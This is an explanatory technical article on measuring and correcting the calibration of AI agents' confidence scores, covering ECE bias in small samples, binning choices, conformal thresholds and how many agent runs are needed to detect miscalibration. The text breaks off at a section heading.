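# How many agent runs it takes to calibrate uncertainty, and what they cost

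## What is measured, and why the data are scarce

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling software tools and reading the results before choosing its next action. Some agents also output an estimate of the probability that they will complete the task correctly. If these estimates match how often the agent succeeds, an operator can use them to decide which results to accept, which to pass to a person, and when to stop a failing attempt. Checking whether they match, and correcting them if they don't, requires finished attempts with known outcomes, so the supply of such attempts limits how much anyone can know about an agent's reliability.

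### A run and its outcome

A run, or trajectory, is an agent's whole attempt at a task, including all its actions, the tool results and the final outcome. For example, a customer asks an airline's customer service agent to move a return flight to the following day. The agent asks for the customer's ID, calls one tool to fetch the booking and another to search for seats, looks up the airline's rule on changes, asks the customer to accept the fee, and calls a third tool to change the booking. It then outputs a confidence of 0.90.

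The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of customer-service test tasks, decides the outcome by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) adds that the agent's messages must also contain all the information the task called for. If the agent moved the outbound flight by mistake, the run scores 0, however smoothly the conversation went. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a single check on the end state doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction. The check gives a clear label, but only one per run.

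The confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the run succeeds. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compare scores computed from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, scores based on agreement among repeated runs, and scores the model produces when prompted to judge its own transcript. All of these scores must refer to the end of the run. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines the target as the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far, which differs from the probability that the current step is correct. Because many routes can lead to the same goal, it is often unclear what counts as a correct step, whereas an outcome such as changing the right flight has a clear meaning.

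### Ten runs worked by hand

A score is calibrated if 80% of the runs that receive a score of 0.8 succeed, and likewise for every other value. The ten made-up runs below show how researchers measure miscalibration.

| Run | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.7225 |
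| 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.4225 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The signed gap is mean confidence minus success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The confidence scores average 0.725 and half the runs succeed, so the gap is +0.225.

Expected calibration error (ECE) asks for more, since it looks at high and low scores separately. It sorts the runs into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gaps:

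$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\bar{c}_b$ their mean confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ their success rate. With five bins of equal width, runs 1 to 5 share the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.91 and a success rate of 0.60, a gap of 0.31. Runs 6 to 8 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and a success rate of one third, a gap of 0.367. Runs 9 and 10 are underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.30 and a success rate of 0.50, a gap of 0.20. Weighted by bin size, the gaps give an ECE of 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.367 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.305. The signed gap is smaller because the underconfidence at the bottom cancels part of the overconfidence at the top. The ECE also depends on the number of bins, and with ten instead of five it is 0.425 for the same ten runs.

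AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. Runs 1 and 2 each outrank all five failures. Run 4 outranks four and ties with run 3, run 6 outranks three, and run 9 outranks one. The total is 18.5 of 25, an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

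The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. For this agent it is 0.301, the average of the table's last column. Reporting a confidence of 0.5 on every run would give 0.25, so the agent's confidences are worse than a constant when read as probabilities, even though they rank the runs fairly well.

With real agents, too, correcting the level of the estimates does not improve their order. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents estimate the chance that a finished patch was correct, on 100 software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% against a true success rate of 35%, a signed gap of +0.38. Passing the estimates through a simple fitted curve cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Because the curve is increasing, it does not change the order of the estimates, and their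 AUROC was a poor 0.58.

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the stated confidence of a small Llama model on simulated household tasks. The original scores ranked failures above successes more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.293. Recalibration reduced the ECE to below 0.001 but raised the AUROC only to 0.498, because the fitted curve mapped nearly every score to the average success rate. The recalibrated score still had the lowest ECE of the four scores compared on that run.

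### Thresholds and tests

Many operators want a rule more than a probability: accept this run, send that one to a person. A conformal threshold is a cut-off taken from the ranked scores of held-out runs so that a stated error rate holds on average. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, set it for agents as follows. Choose a tolerated rate $\alpha$, then take the most permissive cut-off for which

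$$\frac{1 + \text{number of accepted failures}}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With the ten runs above and $\alpha = 0.2$, accepting every score of 0.90 or more lets one failure through (run 3), which gives (1 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 0.18. Lowering the cut-off to 0.85 lets a second failure through and gives 3/11 = 0.27, which is above $\alpha$. The cut-off is therefore 0.90, which keeps the probability that a new run is both accepted and a failure at or below 0.2. The failure rate among accepted runs can be higher than 0.2. Here, four of the ten runs are accepted, and one of those four failed.

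The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that old and new runs come from the same source, so their order carries no information. Giving the agent a new search tool breaks this assumption. Other conformal methods take the cut-off from a ranked list. *TECP* (2025), which builds sets of candidate answers, sorts $n$ uncertainty scores from low to high and uses the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, as the cut-off. Coverage is the share of new cases for which such a guarantee holds.

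A study's statistical power is the probability that its test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. If an agent's true signed gap is +0.10, a study with a power of 0.8 for gaps of that size would detect it in eight out of ten repetitions, on average. A report of "no significant miscalibration" means little unless the reader knows how small a gap the study could reliably detect.

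### Three claims on the same runs

Labelled runs have three uses, and each tends to use them up for the others.

Agent runs have three uses in calibration. The first is fitting a calibrator, a model that turns raw signals into a probability of success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a logistic regression on features of the whole run. The second is setting a threshold. The third is testing the calibrator or threshold on runs that were not used to make it.

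The separation matters because a fitted correction always looks good on its own data. Subtracting 0.225 from each of the ten scores in the table makes the signed gap exactly zero, but a correction fitted this way would do the same for any ten runs, so the zero is no evidence that it will work on an eleventh. Thresholds have a similar problem. If the same runs are used to train a score and set its cut-off, the score looks sharper on them than it will on new runs, and this error carries over to the cut-off.

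Testing on separate tasks avoids biased results but leaves fewer tasks for calibration and for testing. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) sets a conformal threshold on 70% of its tasks and tests it on the other 30%. The airline portion of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has 50 tasks, so the same split would leave 35 for the threshold and 15 for the test, before setting any aside to fit a calibrator. The paper counts the held-out split as a drawback of conformal methods and favors accepting an answer when repeated runs of the agent agree, since that needs no calibration set. But repetition requires more runs, and estimating the success rate at a given level of agreement still requires known outcomes.

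Cross-fitting eases the competition between fitting and testing for runs. Lin and colleagues split their runs into two halves, fit a calibrator on each half and score it on the other. Every run is used for both fitting and testing, but no calibrator is tested on runs it was fitted on. This evaluates the fitting procedure rather than the final calibrator, which is fitted on all the runs, leaving none to test it on.

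### Why steps do not multiply the data

An agent that outputs a confidence at every step produces dozens of scores per run, but each run still has only one outcome. Lin and colleagues collected 512 runs of a Qwen model on the household tasks, averaging 33.5 steps, so their roughly 17,000 scored steps share 512 outcomes. When a run fails, every step gets the label 0, and repeating that label adds no information.

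Copying each of the ten runs in the table thirty times would give 300 rows with the same ECE, the same AUROC and no new information, but a program that treated the rows as independent would report far narrower error margins. Steps in a real run are not exact copies, because their scores vary, but they all share the run's outcome. Hathidara, who labels each step with the outcome of its attempt, acknowledges that error margins computed by resampling single steps understate the uncertainty for this reason. Lin and colleagues resample whole runs. On the household tasks they resample whole games, because their 512 runs covered only 134 distinct games and repeats of one game share its difficulty.

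Pooling steps also gives longer runs more weight in the average. Failed runs often last longer because the agent keeps trying until it reaches its step limit. In the Llama experiment, 31.7% of runs succeeded, but they contributed only 11.0% of the steps, so a calibration error computed over steps mostly reflects the long failed runs.

Conformal methods have the same problem and solve it the same way. Opoku and Banahene treat the complete run as one statistical object, so its steps may depend on each other in any way and only whole runs have to be exchangeable. For the same reason, in robotics, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces each trajectory to its highest anomaly score before setting a threshold.

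Labelling each step as right or wrong produces more labels, but they measure the calibration of individual steps, and an agent can be calibrated on every step without being calibrated on the whole run. Lin and colleagues give a small example in which one coin toss decides both steps of a two-step task. The agent gives each step a confidence of one half, which is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives a predicted success rate of one quarter for the run, but the true rate is one half if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

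Step-level data do show where in a run the scores go wrong. On 300 question-answering runs, Lin and colleagues found a signed gap of −0.166 (underconfidence) at the first step and +0.320 (overconfidence) at the sixth. The pooled ECE of 0.125 does not show this change. Only 15 of the 300 runs reached a sixth step, so the +0.320 figure is based on 15 outcomes.

### What each outcome costs

Zhang and colleagues name data scarcity as one of the field's basic difficulties, because each trajectory is an "expensive execution involving LLM inference, tool interactions, and human evaluation". Every run requires all three again. A run takes dozens of model calls, where a single question takes one. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a coding run could take about 15 minutes, so 100 consecutive runs could take 25 hours for one model. Tools add delays and breakdowns. Lin and colleagues scheduled 512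 Llama runs but kept 416, because the planning program that supplied their step labels hung in three batches of 32, and they discarded each of those batches whole. Outside a simulator, some runs cannot be repeated under the same conditions, since an agent that has sent a message or deleted a file has changed the conditions for the next attempt.

Labelling takes little work when a program can compare two databases, and much more when someone has to read the result. Zhang and colleagues used another language model for most of the reading, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a checked subset. This saves labour but leaves perhaps one label in ten or twenty wrong. If the judging model is biased in one direction, more runs won't average out the error.

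Tasks are also scarce. Bouchard and Chauhan used four sets containing 200, 114, 114 and 50 tasks. Strong agents leave even less usable data, because AUROC compares failures with successes and strong agents rarely fail. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 0.965 for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom customer service. At that rate, a set of 114 tasks yields about four failures. Lin and colleagues call the scarcity of labelled trajectories from realistic settings the shared bottleneck of the three open problems they consider most closely.

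### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use mathematics and simulation to work out how a calibration measure behaves at a given number of runs, because they set the true calibration and can check how far the estimate is from it. The results apply to the scores and outcomes they assume, and real agents may produce more unusual ones. Re-analyzing recorded agent runs provides realistic scores, lengths and failure rates, but the true calibration remains unknown, and each set of recordings is only one sample of the runs that could have occurred.

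Repeated-run experiments run an agent on the same task many times, as *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* does with ten runs on each of 100 tasks. They separate chance variation within a task from differences in difficulty between tasks, which a single run per task cannot do. Transfer and replay experiments test whether old or borrowed runs can replace new ones. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, tests whether a predictor of success stays calibrated on a new agent system. A good result supports borrowing runs only between the two systems tested.

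A language model usually plays the customer in the example, so comparisons with human users are relevant. Bouchard and Chauhan used a single model at its least random setting as their simulated customer, which removes a source of noise from the measurements. Real customers reintroduce that variation, and only runs with them can show how much it worsens the calibration.

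## Why calibration error looks too high in small samples

An agent with perfectly calibrated confidence scores will still have a positive ECE on almost any finite set of runs. Suppose it gives a score of 0.5 on ten runs, and each run has an even chance of success. Only about a quarter of such sets will have exactly five successes. In the rest, the success rate differs from 0.5 by chance, and the ECE counts the difference as miscalibration. Because the ECE averages absolute gaps, a bin with two successes too many does not offset a bin with two too few. These gaps are larger when each bin holds fewer runs.

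### The size of the bias

Take $n$ independent runs with perfectly calibrated scores and sort them into $B$ bins of $n/B$ runs each. Suppose the probability of success is close to $p$ in every bin. A single outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, so the success rate in a bin varies around its true value with standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n/B}} = \sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With more than a handful of runs per bin, the gap between mean confidence and success rate roughly follows a normal distribution centered on zero. The average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. All bins have equal weight, so the expected ECE is the same as the expected gap in one bin:

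$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For success rates near one half, the formula gives these values for an agent with no miscalibration at all:

| Runs | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

An ECE of 0.13 from 100 runs and ten bins is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. Halving the bias takes four times as many runs or a quarter as many bins. The bias is smaller for agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, because their outcomes vary less. At a success rate of 0.9, the bias for 100 runs and ten bins falls from 0.13 to about 0.08.

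The formula assumes independent runs. If repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, the success rate in a bin varies more and the bias is larger. If all repeats of a task have the same score and outcome, $n$ should be the number of tasks, not the number of runs.

Subtracting the tabulated value from a measured ECE overcorrects when the agent is miscalibrated, because the bias shrinks as the true error grows. With 100 runs and ten bins, $s$ is 0.16. If every bin has a true gap of 0.16, the noise rarely reverses the gap's sign, so most of the noise cancels and the expected ECE is 0.18. If the true gap is 0.32, the expected ECE is also 0.32. Because the expected ECE rises only from 0.13 to 0.18 as the true error goes from zero to 0.16, it is hard to tell from a measured ECE in that range how miscalibrated an agent is.

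### Checking the bias by simulation

Real scores rarely fill the bins equally, but a short simulation gives the bias for any set of scores:

1. Keep the study's $n$ confidence scores as they are.
2. For each score, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and record a success if it is below the score.
3. Compute the ECE with the same code and the same bins as in the study.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times and average the results.

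The simulated agent is calibrated by construction, so its average measured calibration error is the bias when the true error is zero. Researchers can also use the full set of simulated values, called the calibrated null, to test for miscalibration.

If 100 scores between 0.45 and 0.55 are split equally into ten bins, the average calibration error should be about 0.12. The formula gives 0.126, which is slightly high because it uses a normal curve to approximate the outcomes of the ten runs in each bin. If the 100 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 instead, the average should be about 0.10.

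The ten worked runs had an ECE of 0.305 with five bins and 0.425 with ten. With so few runs, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated agent with the same scores can be calculated exactly. It is 0.18 with five bins and 0.25 with ten, which is more than half of the measured value in both cases.

### What wide bins hide

Using fewer bins reduces the upward bias but introduces a downward error. Suppose an agent gives a score of 0.82 on half its tasks and succeeds on 98% of them, and gives 0.98 on the other half and succeeds on 82%. Every score is wrong by 0.16. A bin that runs from 0.8 to 1 contains both groups, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and a success rate of 0.90, so the errors cancel and the ECE is zero even with unlimited data.

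Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned calibration error is never larger than the true one, and that it can be far smaller. For any choice of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02. Using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice that.

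Wide bins can also make a recalibrated agent look better than it is. Suppose a researcher uses cross-fitting with two equal halves of the runs, and each calibrator outputs the average success rate of the half it was fitted on. If the first half succeeded 30% of the time and the second 36%, the first calibrator predicts 30% for the second half, which is 0.06 too low, and the second predicts 36% for the first half, which is 0.06 too high. Both predictions fall into the same bin, so the errors cancel exactly. This may be why Lin and colleagues found an ECE below 0.001 for a recalibrated Llama agent on 416 runs. At a success rate of 31.7%, even a perfectly calibrated constant score would have an expected ECE of about 0.02 on 416 fresh runs, even with a single bin.

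### How many bins, and which kind

More bins mean more noise, and fewer bins hide more. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both errors into one bound. For bins of equal width, the expected distance between the measured ECE and the true calibration error is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}} ,$$

where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the true success probability changes with the score. The first term covers what the bins hide and shrinks as $B$ grows. The second covers the noise and grows with $B$. Their sum is smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to the cube root of $n$, and Futami and Fujisawa derived the same growth rate for bins that hold equal numbers of runs. Eight times as many runs justify twice as many bins, and they halve the bound.

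The rule gives how fast the number of bins should grow with the number of runs, but not the exact number to use. With $L = 1$ and 100 runs, the bound is smallest near ten bins, but at 0.57 it is still too loose to justify that choice. Taking the cube root of the number of runs gives about four bins for 50 runs, five for 100, six for 200 and ten for 1,000. For samples of 50 to 200 runs, these low numbers are safer because the noise with ten or 15 bins is as large as many of the errors researchers hope to detect.

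The bins can have equal widths or equal counts. Agents often give high scores, which leaves most equal-width bins nearly empty. If 80 of 100 runs have scores above 0.8, five equal-width bins put those 80 runs in one bin and leave 20 for the other four. Five equal-count bins hold 20 runs each, so they split the 80 high-scoring runs across four bins and give each bin's success rate similar precision.

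### Simulations with realistic scores

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect of these choices. For each of ten image classifiers, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of its scores and another to its success rate at each score. They then generated artificial datasets from the curves. Because the curves determined the true calibration error, they could subtract it from the measured value and average the difference over 1,000 datasets. They used squared gaps and took the square root at the end, so their figures do not match the absolute ECE exactly.

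The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated scores. At 200 examples, a measured error of 12% with equal-width bins could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. Even at 5,000 examples, a perfectly calibrated model could appear to be off by 2%. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size, consistent with the cube-root rule. For perfectly calibrated scores, it was four or fewer. Equal-count bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins, most clearly when the scores were crowded near 1.

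The paper's own method, the monotonic sweep, sets the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until the success rate falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number. The reasoning is that a sensible score should rise with the probability of success, so a fall probably comes from noise. For the ten runs in the worked example, three bins have success rates of 1/3, 1/3 and 3/4, and adding a fourth produces a fall. The sweep stops at three bins, where the absolute ECE is 0.225.

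The sweep's bias, averaged over the simulated datasets, was about a third smaller than that of the next best method, and its advantage was greatest in small samples. Roelofs and colleagues also used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for seven classifiers with the sweep and three with the standard 15-bin ECE.

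The sweep has two weaknesses that matter for agents. It uses too many bins when the scores are already well calibrated, so some upward bias remains. It also relies on success becoming more likely as the score rises, which is not true of every agent. The Llama agent that Lin and colleagues tested usually scored its failures above its successes. On such scores, the sweep would probably stop at a single bin and return only the absolute value of the signed gap, which hides that the scores are in the wrong order.

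### A language model's answers, subsampled

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, showed the effect of sample size on ECE with a real language model. They compared the probabilities that DeepSeek-8B assigned to "he" and "she" in 771 sentences with human annotators' choices. They then computed the ECE of 100 random subsets at each of five sizes. The last column of the table below is a rough correction, explained after the table.

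| Items | Mean ECE | Reported standard deviation | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The mean ECE is higher in small subsets, but only by 0.023 at 50 items, much less than the 0.18 that the formula gives for a calibrated score with 50 runs and ten bins. The increase is small because the model is so badly miscalibrated that noise seldom reverses the true gaps between its confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated agent's ECE would rise much more as the sample shrank.

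The reported spread is too small for the larger subsets. Two subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences share about 324, so their ECEs are more alike than those of two independent samples would be. At 771 items every subset would be identical and the spread would be zero. The last column divides the spread by $\sqrt{(771-n)/770}$, the standard correction for averages of samples drawn without replacement. The corrected values fall roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as they should for independent samples. Subsampling a small set of agent runs to find out how many are enough causes the same problem. The table also covers only single predictions from one model, so it leaves out the extra variation from long runs and repeated tasks.

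### Subtracting the noise

Kumar and colleagues studied a correction from weather forecasting that works on squared gaps. In each bin, it subtracts an estimate of how much of the squared gap is due to chance:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(g_b^2 - v_b\right), \qquad v_b = \frac{1}{n_b-1}\,\bar y_b\,(1-\bar y_b) .$$

Here $g_b$ is the gap between mean confidence and success rate in bin $b$, and the subtracted term $v_b$ estimates the variance of that success rate. Without this subtraction, every bin adds about $p(1-p)/n$ to the total, so the bias grows with the number of bins. Subtracting $v_b$ leaves errors that are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they largely cancel.

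In the ten-run example with five bins, the three occupied bins have squared gaps of 0.096, 0.134 and 0.040, and chance terms of 0.060, 0.111 and 0.250. Subtracting each chance term from its squared gap and weighting the results by bin size gives −0.017. A squared error can't be negative, so the sensible estimate is zero, even though the ordinary ECE of the same runs is 0.305. Ten runs are too few to tell this agent from a calibrated one.

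Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of runs needed to estimate the squared error to within 50% is proportional to the number of bins, $B$, without the correction and to $\sqrt B$ with it. If the constants were equal, the corrected method would need about a third as many runs with ten bins and a tenth as many with 100. In their experiments on image data, the corrected estimates were much closer to the truth with 100 bins. With ten bins the results were mixed, although the correction avoided very bad estimates.

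The proof assumes that runs are independent and that every bin has at least half as many as an equal split would give. The correction also does not account for errors that wide bins hide. At 50 to 200 runs, the main difficulty is the remaining noise. For a calibrated agent with success rates near one half, 100 runs and ten bins, the corrected squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.011. That is as large as the true squared error of an agent whose scores are off by 0.1 everywhere. The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single study's estimate may be far from the true value.

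For the ordinary ECE with absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues proposed a simulation instead. It adds fresh normal noise to each bin's observed success rate, measures how much the ECE rises on average, and subtracts that rise. They reported good results on image data but had no proof. When the true error is zero, the method removes only part of the bias, because the observed gaps already contain noise and the added noise raises them less than the original noise did. Under the normal approximation, it removes about 41% of the bias, which lowers the bias for 100 runs and ten bins from 0.13 to 0.07.

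### Smoothing instead of binning

With bins, a tiny change in a score can also move a run into a different bin and change the ECE. The exact, unbinned calibration error has a similar problem. An agent that always gives a score of 0.5 and succeeds half the time is perfectly calibrated. If its scores moved to 0.501 on the tasks it completes and 0.499 on the tasks it fails, its calibration error would jump from zero to about 0.5. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) lists this discontinuity among the known drawbacks of ECE.

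Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replaced the bins with a moving average. For each run, they take the outcome minus the confidence and spread this difference over neighboring scores with a bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$. They then average over runs at every point $t$ on the scale and add up the absolute values:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\right| dt .$$

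Smoothing reflects any weight that would fall below 0 or above 1 back into that range. Increasing the smoothing width never increases the smooth ECE, because more positive and negative differences cancel. A binary search can therefore find the one width that equals the smooth ECE it produces, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. For an agent with a smooth ECE of 0.08, the width is also 0.08.

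The smooth ECE of a calibrated agent is zero with unlimited data but above zero on a finite sample, because the formula takes absolute values of noisy averages. For calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same normal approximation gives a smooth ECE of about 0.08 for 50 runs, 0.065 for 100 and 0.05 for 200. At 100 runs, this is lower than the ten-bin ECE on the same scores (0.10) and close to the five-bin ECE (0.07). Smoothing therefore removes the arbitrary choice of bins but leaves much of the upward bias.

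*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) plotted smooth ECE for several recalibration methods on 5,000 examples. The plots showed that one method was clearly faulty, but they made two better ones harder to compare, partly because the plots don't show how informative the recalibrated scores are.

### Measuring on held-out runs

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proved that no method can remove the bias entirely. If an agent always gives a score of 0.5 and succeeds with unknown probability $\theta$, its calibration error is $|\theta - 0.5|$. The expected value of any estimate computed from $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$. No polynomial has a sharp corner like the one in $|\theta - 0.5|$ at 0.5, so every estimator is too high or too low on average for some values of $\theta$.

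Their estimator, V-ECE, errs on the low side. It works as follows:

1. Split the runs into five parts.
2. Fit a calibrator on four of them.
3. For each run in the fifth part, check whether the calibrator raises or lowers the score.
4. If it raises the score, record the outcome minus the original score. If it lowers the score, record the original score minus the outcome.
5. Repeat until each part has been the held-out one, average all the recorded values, and replace a negative average with zero.

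Suppose the calibrator lowers a score of 0.9. The recorded value is 0.9 if the run fails and −0.1 if it succeeds. If such runs have a true success rate of 70%, the values average 0.2, which is the true gap. The calibrator only has to get the direction right, because the held-out outcomes determine the size of the gap. It cannot adapt to luck in those outcomes, because it was fitted on other runs. When it gets the direction wrong, the average goes down. Before the last step, the estimate is therefore at or below the true error on average.

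Replacing negative values with zero weakens this guarantee slightly. For a calibrated agent with 100 runs and a success rate near one half, the result would average about 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a ten-bin ECE.

Berta and colleagues compared the estimators on 176 classifiers. They generated new outcomes for each classifier from a known calibration curve, so they could compare each estimate with the true error. The table gives their results for absolute calibration error. The last column is the sum of the estimation errors divided by the sum of the true errors.

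| Estimator | Median estimate ÷ truth | Estimates above truth | Total error ÷ total true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| ECE, 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% |
| V-ECE, default calibrator | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |
| V-ECE, Beta calibration | 0.84 | 24% | 22% |

The debiased estimator applies only to squared error, where its median ratio was 0.97 and 45% of its estimates were too high. V-ECE's median ratio on squared error was only 0.48, because that measure requires the calibrator to estimate the size of the gap correctly as well as its direction.

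The smallest test set in this comparison had 947 examples, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about samples of 50 to 200. The default calibrator averages many small decision trees, and with 100 runs each set of trees would be trained on only 70 outcomes. Beta calibration, a curve with three parameters, did as well on absolute error and is a better choice for so few runs. Shifting all scores by the same amount is even simpler. When this is tested on the ten worked runs, leaving out one run at a time, the shift always lowers the scores, and V-ECE equals the signed gap, 0.225.

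At these sample sizes, V-ECE can also miss real errors. If an agent is overconfident by 0.05 everywhere and succeeds about half the time, a shift fitted on 80 runs goes in the wrong direction in about 19% of cases. In this example, the estimate averages 0.03 before negative values are set to zero. The method also needs independent runs, so all repeats of a task should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the calibrator may learn a task's difficulty from one repeat and appear to predict the outcome of another.

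### Confidences that cluster on a few values

When a language model states its confidence in words or as a round number, most scores may fall on a few values such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. This violates the cube-root rule's assumption that scores vary continuously. It can also force equal-count bins to split a group of identical scores. If the software orders ties by outcome, it will then put the successes in one bin and the failures in another, which inflates the measured calibration error.

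Equal-width bins have edges at these round numbers. With ten bins, a score of 0.9 may go into the bin below or above the edge, depending on the software. For the same ten worked runs, putting scores that fall on an edge in the lower bin gives the ECE of 0.425 reported earlier, and putting them in the upper bin gives 0.355.

It is simpler to treat each distinct score as its own group, as Kumar and colleagues do in defining their estimator for a model that outputs a limited set of probabilities. All runs in a group have the same score, so errors at different scores cannot cancel out within it. The number of groups also stays fixed as the sample grows, so the bias of the ordinary ECE falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, faster than the cube-root rate for continuous scores.

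Suppose 100 runs have 20 scores of 0.95, 40 of 0.9, 30 of 0.8 and 10 of 0.7. If the agent is calibrated, the expected ECE is

$$\frac{0.8}{n}\sum_b\sqrt{n_b\,c_b(1-c_b)} \approx 0.05 ,$$

where $c_b$ is the score shared by group $b$. That is well below the 0.13 for ten equally filled bins near one half, because there are fewer groups and the outcomes at high scores vary less.

Scores that occur in only a few runs still cause problems. A single run with a score of 0.85 has a gap of either 0.15 or 0.85, whatever the agent's true calibration, and the debiased formula would divide by zero. With four groups, the proof by Kumar and colleagues requires each group to have at least 12.5% of runs, so the ten runs at 0.7 fall slightly short. Merging them with the 30 runs at 0.8 solves this and loses little detail, since the two scores are close. Researchers should use only the scores to decide which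 groups to merge, before they look at the outcomes, because otherwise they could choose the grouping that makes the agent look best.

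## How many runs are needed to detect miscalibration

The simplest check of an agent's confidence is whether it is too high or too low on average. The signed gap measures this without bins, and any more detailed test needs at least as many runs.

### The signed gap

Let $d$ be the true gap and $s^2$ the variance, across runs, of confidence minus outcome. Over $n$ independent runs, the measured gap varies around $d$ with a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. A test at the 5% level reports miscalibration when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. Therefore

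$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}, \qquad n = \frac{7.84\,s^2}{d^2} .$$

The variance $s^2$ equals the Brier score minus the squared gap, so a small pilot study is enough to estimate it roughly. For a calibrated agent, $s^2$ is the average of $c(1-c)$ over the confidences $c$, which is about 0.2 when the confidences are near 0.7. With $s^2 = 0.2$, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 157 runs, and detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 627. Showing that one agent's gap is 0.10 larger than another's takes twice as many runs of each agent, about 314.

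Large calibration errors take few runs to detect. Fewer than 20 would usually be enough to detect the gap of +0.38 that Kaddour and colleagues measured on 100 coding tasks. With one run per task, a study can reliably detect a gap of 0.18 or more on 50 tasks, and 0.09 or more on 200 tasks. For the ten runs in the worked example, $s^2$ is 0.301 − 0.225² = 0.25, so they could reliably detect only a gap of 0.44 or more. The measured gap of 0.225 is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

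### Errors that cancel

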